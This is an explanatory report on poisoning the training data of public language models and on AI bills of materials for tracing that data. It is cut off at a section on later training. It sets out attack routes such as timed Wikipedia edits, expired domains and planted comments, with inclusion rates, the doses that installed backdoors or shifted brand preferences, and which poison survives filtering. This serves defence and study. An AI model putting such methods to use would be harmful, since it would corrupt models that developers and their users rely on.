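# Data Poisoning of Public AI Models and AI Bills of Materials for Tracing Training Data

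## Training data, public models and bills of materials: the background

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that an AI model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are vulnerable because they learn mostly from text that their developers did not write and have not read. Many of these models are also public, meaning anyone can download one, change it and publish the result, so a fault in one model can spread to others. Security agencies and software firms have proposed a remedy adapted from ordinary software, the AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and code that went into an AI system. How much an AIBOM can do about bad training text depends on how developers build models and on what the original software lists were designed to do.

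### How a language model is made, and who can write to its data

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the model predicts text well. Building one begins with a crawl, in which software follows links across the web and saves a copy of each page. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many take copies from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes free archives of the web. Anyone who can put text on a public page can add to the data at this stage, including website owners, wiki editors, readers who comment on news articles and programmers who upload code to public repositories.

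A raw crawl is full of duplicates, advertising and broken fragments. Developers filter it with simple rules and with small models that score each page for quality, then mix the remaining text with books, scientific papers and code. The result is the pretraining corpus, and a large one holds billions of documents, far more than any staff could read. Outsiders normally cannot change the data during filtering, but they can write text that resembles what the filters keep. The chance that text planted on the web ends up in the corpus is its inclusion probability.

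In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The training program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody adds text during this stage, but the procedure doesn't check whether the text is true or written in good faith, so a prankster's page changes the parameters by the same rule as an encyclopaedia article. When pretraining ends, the parameters contain no index of the pages that shaped them.

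A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. These are typically questions with good answers, or pairs of answers labeled with the one people preferred. Contractors write some of the examples, and other models generate some. Developers also take examples from datasets that volunteers have uploaded to public sites, or from their own users' conversations. So contractors, uploaders and sometimes ordinary users can put examples into the fine-tuning data. A fine-tuning set is easier to inspect than a web corpus, but each example in it has more influence on the model.

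Finally, the developer releases the model, either by keeping the parameters on its own servers and selling access or by publishing them for download. Anyone who downloads the model can train it further on any data and publish the result under a new name.

### Poisoning, backdoors and belief manipulation

Poisoning is any tampering with training examples that is meant to affect the model. For example, a volunteer could poison a flower-recognition model by relabeling the tulips as daffodils in a public collection of photographs used to train it. The model would then label tulips as daffodils.

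A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a cookery assistant might answer questions normally but reply in rhyme whenever a question includes the words "marmalade teapot". The rhyming is the backdoor and the phrase is the trigger. A trigger can also be a broader condition, such as any question that mentions a Tuesday.

Belief manipulation shifts a model's ordinary answers towards a claim or a preference, without needing a trigger. For example, someone could publish many web pages praising an invented brand of pencil, so that a model trained on them recommends that brand to everybody who asks about pencils.

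A tester who does not know the trigger can question a backdoored model for weeks and see nothing odd. Belief manipulation is visible to every user, but it looks like an ordinary opinion or mistake. Models make many mistakes without being attacked, and the web is full of false statements that nobody planted to influence a model, so a false answer is weak evidence of an attack. A false answer may also come from outside the training data, as when a chatbot searches the web and repeats a false claim from a page it has just fetched. This does not change the model's parameters. Poisoning in the strict sense does, and it can require little text. In published experiments, 250 planted documents have been enough to install a backdoor.

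### Open weights, closed data

Developers call a model's trained parameters "weights", and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A developer can publish the weights without publishing the training data. Meta did this with its Llama models, whereas the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, published both for its OLMo models. Someone who has only the weights can run the model, test it and train it further, but cannot extract a list of its sources, because the weights are numbers to which every training document contributed a little.

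Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the software-security group SAFECode, says developers may withhold datasets that contain patient records or customer behaviour, or that they regard as intellectual property. She notes that an outsider's bill of materials for a wholly closed model may list only the vendor's name, the model's version and a hash of the file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. Comparing hashes can prove that two people hold the same model, but it can't show what data the model was trained on.

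Most people who build on public models pick an existing model, called the parent, from a model hub and make a derivative model from it. A model hub is a public site, such as Hugging Face, where people upload and download models and datasets. Fine-tuning adjusts the parent's parameters. Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. In distillation, a new model learns from text that the older model generated, so it copies the older model's behaviour but not its parameters.

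In each case the derivative inherits from the parent, including its faults. Fine-tuning a model on legal questions may leave much of its other behaviour unchanged, so a backdoor unrelated to law can survive without the person doing the fine-tuning ever seeing it. Inheritance is not certain, because further training can weaken or erase a behaviour, and the text used to train a distilled model may not contain the trigger. But the maker of the derivative usually has no list of the parent's training data, and anyone who builds on the derivative has even less information. Engineers call a model's chain of parents its lineage. They use the term provenance for the wider record of where a model or dataset came from and what was done to it.

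### What a software bill of materials is for

Ordinary software has had a similar problem for much longer. Programmers build products from other people's components, many of which are free, and those components contain others. The firm that sells a payroll program may not know every component in it, and its customers know less.

In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021). It defined a software bill of materials (SBOM) as a "formal record containing the details and supply chain relationships" of the components in a piece of software, and compared it to the list of ingredients on food packaging. According to the order, developers can use an SBOM to check that their components are up to date, buyers can use it to look for known weaknesses and licence problems, and operators can use it to find out quickly whether a newly discovered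 flaw affects them. The order also called for guidance under which suppliers would give each purchaser an SBOM or post one on a public website.

The order gave the Commerce Department sixty days to define the minimum contents of an SBOM. In July 2021, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, published *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The required data were the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other identifiers, its relationship to the components that depend on it, the author of the record and the date.

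Five months later, a flaw in Log4j caused the kind of emergency that SBOMs are meant for. Log4j is a free component, written in Java, that records what a system is doing, and developers had built it into thousands of other packages. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a feature submitted by a member of the community. The feature contained the flaw, later nicknamed Log4Shell, which could give an attacker broad control of a machine. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported it privately on 24 November 2021, and another party made it public before the maintainers had a repair ready. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first inquiry by a panel that the 2021 order had created, describes what followed. No list existed of where Log4j was in use, and its maintainers, as is normal for free software, did not know who their users were. Firms and their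 vendors "scrambled to discover where they used Log4j". One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response.

The order came before the Log4j incident, but SBOMs do not seem to have helped much in the response. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke with groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having found a vulnerable copy of Log4j that way. The Board blamed inconsistent field descriptions, missing version numbers and a lack of tools for reading SBOMs automatically. The limited scope of the 2021 minimum was probably another reason. It required only top-level components, and Log4j was often several layers down, so a supplier could have met the minimum in full and still left Log4j out.

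The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners abroad have since tightened the standard. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published on 29 July 2026, replaced the NTIA document. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that the new edition has 17 data fields, up from seven, and creates no legal duty. The fields now include a hash of each component, and the list should cover every layer of components. In Washington, however, government pressure has eased. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a 2026 White House budget office memorandum gives federal agencies more discretion over whether to ask their suppliers for SBOMs.

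### From software to AI

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a post that CISA published on 18 August 2023, Lai and Spring argued that AI is a kind of software and that the established rules of software security apply to it. They therefore concluded, in one sentence, that AI models "and their dependencies, including data" belong in software bills of materials. They did not explain how to list the data or in how much detail, though they acknowledged that data management differs in important ways from practice elsewhere in software. Their example of a danger peculiar to AI was inputs crafted to fool a finished model, such as those that could make a car drive incorrectly, and they did not mention poisoned training data.

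In June 2025 Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, published *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, a concept paper from the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries. A longer G7 document proposing what an AIBOM should contain followed in 2026. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) observe that the G7's "minimum elements" are explicitly not mandatory, and that nobody has yet settled which facts every AIBOM should hold.

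Ngo warns that an ordinary SBOM for an AI system may contain nothing about the training data or the parent model. She recommends creating new records after data preparation, at training, at deployment and whenever the model or its data change. CISA's 2026 edition applies to AI software but adds no fields for it, and it lets an SBOM's author leave out files that are not code, which would include a training set.

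Even a complete record of training data would present a difficulty that the makers of SBOMs did not have. Once the Log4j flaw was public, it had an identifier, CVE-2021-44228, and affected particular versions of a well-known component. A firm with a complete and accurate inventory could search for the component's name and find every copy. CISA also expects readers of a good SBOM to be able to conclude that a new flaw does not affect them if the component is not listed.

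Neither step carries over easily to a poisoned document. It has no catalogue number or version, it may read like any other web page, and it may do harm only in combination with a few hundred others. A record that names the dataset containing it may still leave several billion documents to search. The Log4j flaw also went unnoticed for eight years, but once an engineer reported it, everyone knew what to look for. Someone who suspects that a model is poisoned has no such name to search for. They have at most a strange answer from the model, if the trigger has ever been activated, and any document in the dataset might be responsible.

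## How text planted on public websites enters training data

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that planted text was already in the training set and measured the damage it did. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, were the first to show that an outsider with little money could poison datasets that people actually train on. They studied two methods, buying expired web domains and timing edits to Wikipedia. Without poisoning any datasets themselves, they measured how well each method would work.

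### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Attackers can poison datasets that consist of links by buying domains. Many collections of captioned images, which developers use to train models that connect pictures with words, contain only web addresses and captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the maintainers from copying billions of images, so each user downloads them separately from the listed addresses. Some of the domain names eventually lapse because their owners stop paying for them, and anyone can then buy one and serve a different image from the old address.

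Carlini and colleagues looked for lapsed domains in ten such datasets and checked their prices. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their links had stopped working, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release a buyer could already have controlled 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

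To find out whether people still downloaded the datasets this way, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each one and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, for each picture they wanted it to mislabel. The model mislabeled 60% of those pictures. They searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack and found none. Six of the ten datasets now include image hashes, which let downloaders reject changed files, but three newer datasets came out without hashes after the researchers published their warning.

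Text corpora are less exposed to this trick, because Common Crawl and Wikipedia distribute copies of the text itself. An attacker must have the malicious text in place when the copy is made. Volunteers undo most vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopaedia. The snapshot program worked through the articles in a fixed order on a published schedule, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, in most cases to within about 30 minutes. A malicious edit made just before that time would stay in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer soon removed it from the live page.

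They studied 18 months of editing history rather than making test edits, and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid. They combined those delays with the accuracy of their predictions to estimate that an attacker could get a malicious edit into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They were pessimistic about how well an attacker could time the edits, but they ignored the blocks and rate limits that Wikipedia would apply to anyone editing on that scale, so nobody is likely to reach 6.5% in practice. Most of the other languages they examined were easier to poison than English, with estimates as high as 25%, partly because smaller encyclopaedias are copied faster and on a more predictable schedule.

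The researchers reported the problem to Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, and proposed two fixes. The first is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker cannot predict when a given article will be copied. Because volunteers catch vandalism in 2.5 hours on average, the researchers calculated that this would protect 89.5% of articles. The second is to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Lengthening the review window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither fix helps when an edit looks reasonable and nobody reverts it, and both are weaker for rarely read articles and for languages with few moderators.

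Common Crawl has no moderators like Wikipedia's and no trusted earlier copy to compare with. Legitimate websites change all the time, so a large change to a page is not suspicious in itself. Carlini and colleagues left preventing poisoning on the general web as an open problem.

### Comment sections

The general web matters more than Wikipedia because it supplies most of the training text. Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus that the Allen Institute for AI built for its Olmo 3 models, and most of the rest come from Common Crawl. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could plant text on those pages through comment sections. They assumed the attacker was an ordinary web user who doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit and has no access to any developer's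 systems.

They estimate the inclusion probability as a product of three terms:

*P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)*

A page is injectable if an outsider can put text on it. The text is captured if it remains after a program converts the page's code into plain text. It is not filtered if the page then passes every check the developer applies before training.

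For the first term, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced the real comments in the saved copies of those pages with their own short questions and answers, which averaged about 38 words. They then ran Resiliparse, the conversion program that the Allen Institute used for Dolma 3, on the altered copies. Resiliparse discards menus and other material outside a page's main content, but it kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

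For the third term, they ran the converted pages through Dolma 3's published filters. Simple rules that reject pages for faults such as extreme length or heavy repetition passed 28.8% of the pages. Filters for English text passed 40.4% of those, and a small model that scores writing quality passed 47.1% of what remained, so 5.5% of the converted pages passed all three stages. The table shows how many of 100,000 crawled pages remain after each step of the whole sequence.

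| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted comment survives conversion to text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality model | 47.1% | 134 |

The inclusion probability is therefore about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction, but the figures for the separate stages support the lower number.

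Very little of the loss is due to the planted text being malicious. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments, compared with 5.5% of pages with planted ones. They assess each page as a whole, and 38 words seldom change the result. Pages with comments also passed at a rate similar to that of the rest of the web. About 11.6% of them passed both the simple rules and the English filters, while 15.1% of 252.6 billion documents passed the corresponding stage when the Allen Institute built Dolma 3, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

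Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's 0.067%. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the 0.13% is a share of the pages crawled and the 0.067% is a share of the finished corpus. Filtering removes most of the crawl, so a campaign that commented on every available page would reach more than 0.13% of the finished corpus. The comparison therefore probably understates the exposure by number of documents, but it overstates the exposure by number of words, since each of those pages would contain only a few dozen planted words.

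To get *n* documents into the corpus at inclusion probability *p*, an attacker has to try to plant text on *n*/*p* pages. In published experiments, 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor. With an inclusion probability of 0.0013, getting that many into the corpus would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider well within reach of automated commenting. Shifting a model's ordinary opinions might take a different number of documents, as the 250 comes from work on backdoors.

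Only about 6,500 of those 190,000 pages would have a comment section. The 190,000 estimate assumes that the attacker tries pages blindly, and an attacker who could tell in advance which pages take comments would need far fewer attempts. However, in a separate count in the paper's appendix, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts from people without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the inclusion probability would drop to about 0.03% and the number of attempts would rise above 800,000, though a determined attacker can register accounts. The 23% is a rough guide because the page totals in the appendix do not match those in the main text.

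### How far the estimate can be trusted

Graf and colleagues ran their tests on private copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites and their users. They confirmed that a posted comment appears in the page's code and in the converted text. This shows that the route exists, but the tests left out the spam filters, posting limits and human moderators that a real campaign would meet, all of which would lower the probability of a comment reaching training data. The estimate also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already saved, so it doesn't account for the chance that a crawler never returns to a page after the comment goes up. The large AI companies' own crawlers may visit different pages.

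Another weakness is that the 5.5% comes from one developer's filters, and pass rates vary widely between filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested reconstructions of the filters behind several public datasets on output from Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate mistakes. The filters for C4 passed 50.8% of this output, those for FineWeb 13.0%, and those for DCLM-baseline 0.1%. Ordinary crawled pages passed the same filters at rates of 15.3%, 8.7% and 0.2%, which were low partly because most of the pages were not in English.

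If pages with comments pass the filters at the same rates as ordinary pages, these figures can replace the last term of Graf and colleagues' formula. Getting 250 documents included would then take about 70,000 attempts with C4's filters and several million with DCLM-baseline's. This calculation is rough because the datasets' builders also used different text-extraction programs, but it suggests that the 190,000 figure could be wrong by more than a factor of ten for another developer.

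None of the filters that Zhang and colleagues tested removed text because it was false. Most of the Poison Fountain text that was rejected failed a formatting rule that rejected genuine technical documentation even more often. The filters used for StarCoder2, a model that writes programs, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, although hand-checking found errors in two thirds of the Poison Fountain samples. Zhang and colleagues also tested training examples from three published poisoning attacks, which passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean originals.

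Zhang and colleagues also found some evidence in real crawls. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three websites that were running tools of this kind. One of the tools, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. Two earlier crawls had saved 36 pages of the maze, and the researchers found one of them in the part of the published FineWeb dataset that came from those crawls. Their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters had passed 3% of such pages, so they would expect about one of the 36 to get through. A single page is weak evidence, but it agrees with the simulation and shows that deliberately useless text can pass through every stage. All three websites belonged to the people who made the tools, so we can't infer from this how comments on other people's sites would fare. Another audit of Common Crawl, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*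 (2026), found pages from a pro-Kremlin propaganda network.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that buying online advertisements does not get text into Common Crawl's archive. Advertising seems easier than other ways of putting text on other people's pages, because anyone can buy space through an advertising network and the site's owner does not approve each advertisement. But Common Crawl saves the code that a website sends without running its scripts, and a script requests the advertisement only when somebody opens the page in a browser. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements; 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders.

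They then visited 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that does run scripts. About three quarters of the slots now held an advertisement inside a frame, which loads content from another company's server. Browsers keep that content separate from the page's text. In 5.6% of the slots, the page itself contained readable text, but this was only Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray fragments of code. The study did not cover sponsored articles or advertisements that a site's owner inserts by hand. Those can become part of a page's text, but an attacker would have to arrange them with each owner separately.

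Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training on them, which can remove planted text. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Poison that depended on exact characters almost disappeared. Strings of random symbols, meant to teach a model to answer with gibberish, survived in 1.2% of pages. Word-for-word repetitions, meant to teach a model to disclose its instructions, survived in 1.0%.

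The other two kinds of poison contained ordinary sentences and survived rewriting much better. One consisted of examples meant to make a model comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appears. The harmful answers survived in 70% of pages, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%, and the backdoor is useless to an attacker if the model never learns the trigger. The other kind consisted of plain claims that one company is better than a rival, and these survived in 65.3% of pages. A good paraphrase preserves meaning, so it will usually preserve a false claim too. Rewriting therefore offers some protection against backdoors but little against belief manipulation, which Graf and colleagues went on to test by training models.

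### Defences before training

The inclusion probability is a product, so a defence that cuts any one term to a tenth also cuts the probability to a tenth, and the attacker needs ten times as many attempts. Website owners control the first term, and developers control the last two.

The most direct measure is for the conversion program to recognise comment sections and either drop them or filter them separately from the main text. Dropping them is already practical. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic websites, used a conversion program called Trafilatura with comment extraction turned off. However, dropping comments also removes useful ones, such as a reader's correction to an article. The measure also doesn't protect against text planted on wikis and forums, where user contributions are the main text, or on pages that an attacker owns.

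Developers could also filter by source, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account or flagging them for closer inspection. This requires recording each document's source and page type. It also penalises articles along with their comments, and a good article may well appear on a site with an open comment form.

Graf and colleagues also propose comparing successive crawls of the same page and treating newly added user text as riskier. This would flag a new comment recommending a brand of car on an old article, but it would also flag honest new comments, which popular pages gain constantly. Developers could at best use the comparison to decide where to look. Carlini and colleagues had earlier suggested trusting content only if it appears on many different websites. That would stop someone who controls a few sites, but a comment campaign that spreads the same claim over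 thousands of unrelated sites could pass the test.

Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the content itself, for instance by testing whether a program runs correctly or a stated fact is true. They also suggest monitoring public announcements for warnings. All three websites whose output they found in Common Crawl had been named on Reddit, so a developer could have blocked them without analysing their pages. This works against activists who publicise their tools, but a covert attacker would not announce theirs.

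Website owners can require an account before posting, limit how often anyone can post, and use moderation software that catches repetitive comments. They already have a reason to do so, since readers dislike spam. WordPress runs a large share of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could close many of them to anonymous posting at once. But the owner of a neglected blog gains little from protecting someone else's language model and may not have looked at the site in years.

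These defences will not protect all developers equally. Graf and colleagues warn that a campaign of a given size could make up a larger part of the training data in languages with fewer speakers, because there is less text on the web in those languages. They also note that developers who publish their sources and filters, as the Allen Institute does, make it easier for an attacker to check in advance what would get through. The same openness allowed Graf and colleagues to measure the risk and Zhang and colleagues to find the Nepenthes page in FineWeb.

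## How much poisoned text changes a model, and whether later training removes it

Planted text that gets through the filters makes up a tiny part of a training corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of the backdoors they tested depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. For one simple backdoor, 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried. Earlier research on pretraining usually measured the dose as a percentage, which made large models look safer than small ones because developers train large models on more text. An attacker aiming for 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus, for example, would have to plant a billion tokens.

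### The 250-document experiment

The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and corpus size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and trained each setup three times with different random seeds.

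The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with a little ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. At that stage they could not have measured a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because the model would not yet have learned to refuse them.

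They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which comes from the same penalty, −log *p*, that training reduces. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

*perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / N)*

Perplexity is low for fluent prose and high for random strings. If every token has a probability of one in 50, the perplexity is 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text was noticeably damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

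The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and learned the backdoor just as well. Models of different sizes also learned it at a similar stage of training, after processing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

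Clean text probably fails to dilute the poison because it never contains the trigger, so training on it doesn't weaken the model's learned response to the trigger. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution.

General damage to a model's quality does depend on the percentage of poisoned text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share *ε* of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly *Cε^a*, where *C* and *a* are fitted constants that grew with model size. If everything varied smoothly with *ε*, the exponent *a* would be 2, and halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent was not a whole number, which Halder and colleagues propose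 is because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. They used larger shares of poison than backdoor research does, so a developer is unlikely to notice 250 bad documents from a drop in overall quality.

### Other backdoors, and poisoned fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested whether the result held for an attack that did not produce gibberish. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved at many points during its training. They resumed training from one of these copies with poisoned text mixed in, and this time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Training programs process text in batches and adjust the parameters once per batch, so the researchers varied how much poison a batch contained and how often poisoned batches appeared. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned passages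 the model had seen, but the attack required more of them when they were packed densely into a few batches. The researchers suspect that the poison has to appear in a certain number of separate parameter updates.

In one test, the researchers used batches that consisted entirely of poisoned passages, and the model needed about four batches, or 4,000 passages rather than 250, to learn the switch reliably. Packing poisoned text that tightly is inefficient, so an attacker who spread it out might need less. The number needed was similar whether the model had already processed 35,000 batches of clean text or 142,000. Across experiments, extra clean text hardly changes the amount of poisoned text needed, but that amount varies with the behaviour being taught and the training method.

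Fine-tuning followed the same rule. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples decided the outcome, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, through the service that OpenAI offered its customers. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples achieved this in over 80% of triggered answers, whether the whole dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to these results, with *n* for the size of the dataset and *b* for the number of poisoned examples:

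*success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)*

Under the formula, a hundredfold increase in the dataset, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, raises the number of poisoned examples (*b*) needed for an 80% success rate by only about a sixth. The formula's counts, 32 and 37, are lower than those in the experiments, so it is better used for the ratio than for the counts. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit the same data.

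Choices unrelated to the size of the dataset had a larger effect. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and raising it by a factor of 16 reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The content of each example matters too. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a set of fine-tuning attacks on 12 models, attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time on average when each poisoned example mentioned the attacker's chosen name five times, compared with 26.0% when each mentioned it once.

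### How much text shifts an opinion

The 250 documents installed a backdoor that responds to a trigger, but an attacker who wants a model to recommend a product needs no trigger. Graf and colleagues estimated how many planted comments reach a corpus, and also trained models to test how such text affects them. They trained five models, with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3, using about 40 tokens per parameter. Each training set contained poisoned text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna.

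For each pair the researchers wrote 60 short questions with answers, put 40 of them in the training data and kept 20 for testing. A model's score is how often it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models without poison scored between 52% and 56% before fine-tuning. The score of the 1.3-billion-parameter model rose by 11.2 percentage points when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, and by 19.0 points when 0.1% were.

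Graf and colleagues give the doses as percentages of the corpus, so multiplying each percentage by the corpus size gives the approximate number of poisoned tokens. The table lists ten of their 15 results, ordered by that number and all measured before fine-tuning.

| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Model size (parameters) | Share of training tokens | Rise in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
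| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | 4.7 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 |
| 1,040,000 | 260 million | 0.01% | 15.1 |
| 2,600,000 | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2,840,000 | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |

The effect rises almost steadily with the number of poisoned tokens, whatever the size of the model. When a 65-million-parameter model and one 11 times larger received about the same amount of poisoned text, their scores rose by similar amounts, even though the percentage of poisoned text differed tenfold. Above about 2.5 million poisoned tokens, the effect levels off at around 20 points. The token counts are a rough calculation that Graf and colleagues did not make, but they suggest that the absolute amount of poisoned text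 matters for opinions as well as for backdoors, at least before fine-tuning. Opinions shifted a little even with the smallest amount tested, whereas the gibberish backdoor did not work with 100 documents.

### Whether 250 comments would be enough

The documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged about 37 words, or roughly 50 tokens. Because of this difference in length, the two papers together don't show that 250 forum comments can corrupt a model. Graf and colleagues come close to drawing that conclusion when they estimate how many pages a comment campaign would have to try.

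A rough calculation, which appears in neither paper, shows how much this could matter. If the effect depends on the total number of tokens, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the training data to match 420,000 tokens, instead of 250. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, that means trying about 6.5 million pages instead of 190,000. Most pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post about 220,000 comments instead of 6,500, which automated spam could still plausibly manage.

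Neither paper tested whether the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens. Each of the 250 documents paired the trigger with gibberish only once, and the hundreds of random tokens after the trigger may have added little. If so, a short comment could be nearly as effective as a long document. The number of documents would also matter more if, as suspected, a model needs a certain number of separate updates. But every token contributes to the parameter updates, and repeated mentions within an example more than doubled the success rate in *PoisonForge*. The opinion experiments cannot separate the two effects, because all the poisoned texts were short and the number of tokens rose with the number of texts.

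In the opinion experiments, the smallest dose in the table was 26,000 tokens, or about 500 comments. It raised the score of a 65-million-parameter model by 3.0 points before fine-tuning and 1.8 points afterwards. This is a small effect on a very small model, and the researchers did not test so small a dose on a larger one.

The comments differ from the 250 documents in what they teach as well as in length. The documents taught gibberish, almost all of which a developer would remove by rewriting web pages before training, while the comments made claims in ordinary sentences. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) warns against presenting a plausible chain of separately demonstrated steps as an observed attack, and his own analysis doesn't assume that success rates carry over from one experiment to another. The claim about 250 comments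 assumes that they do, despite the differences in both the length of the text and what it teaches.

### What later training removes

After fine-tuning a model on good answers, developers usually add preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards it for succeeding. Any of these stages might erase what the model learned from the poisoned text.

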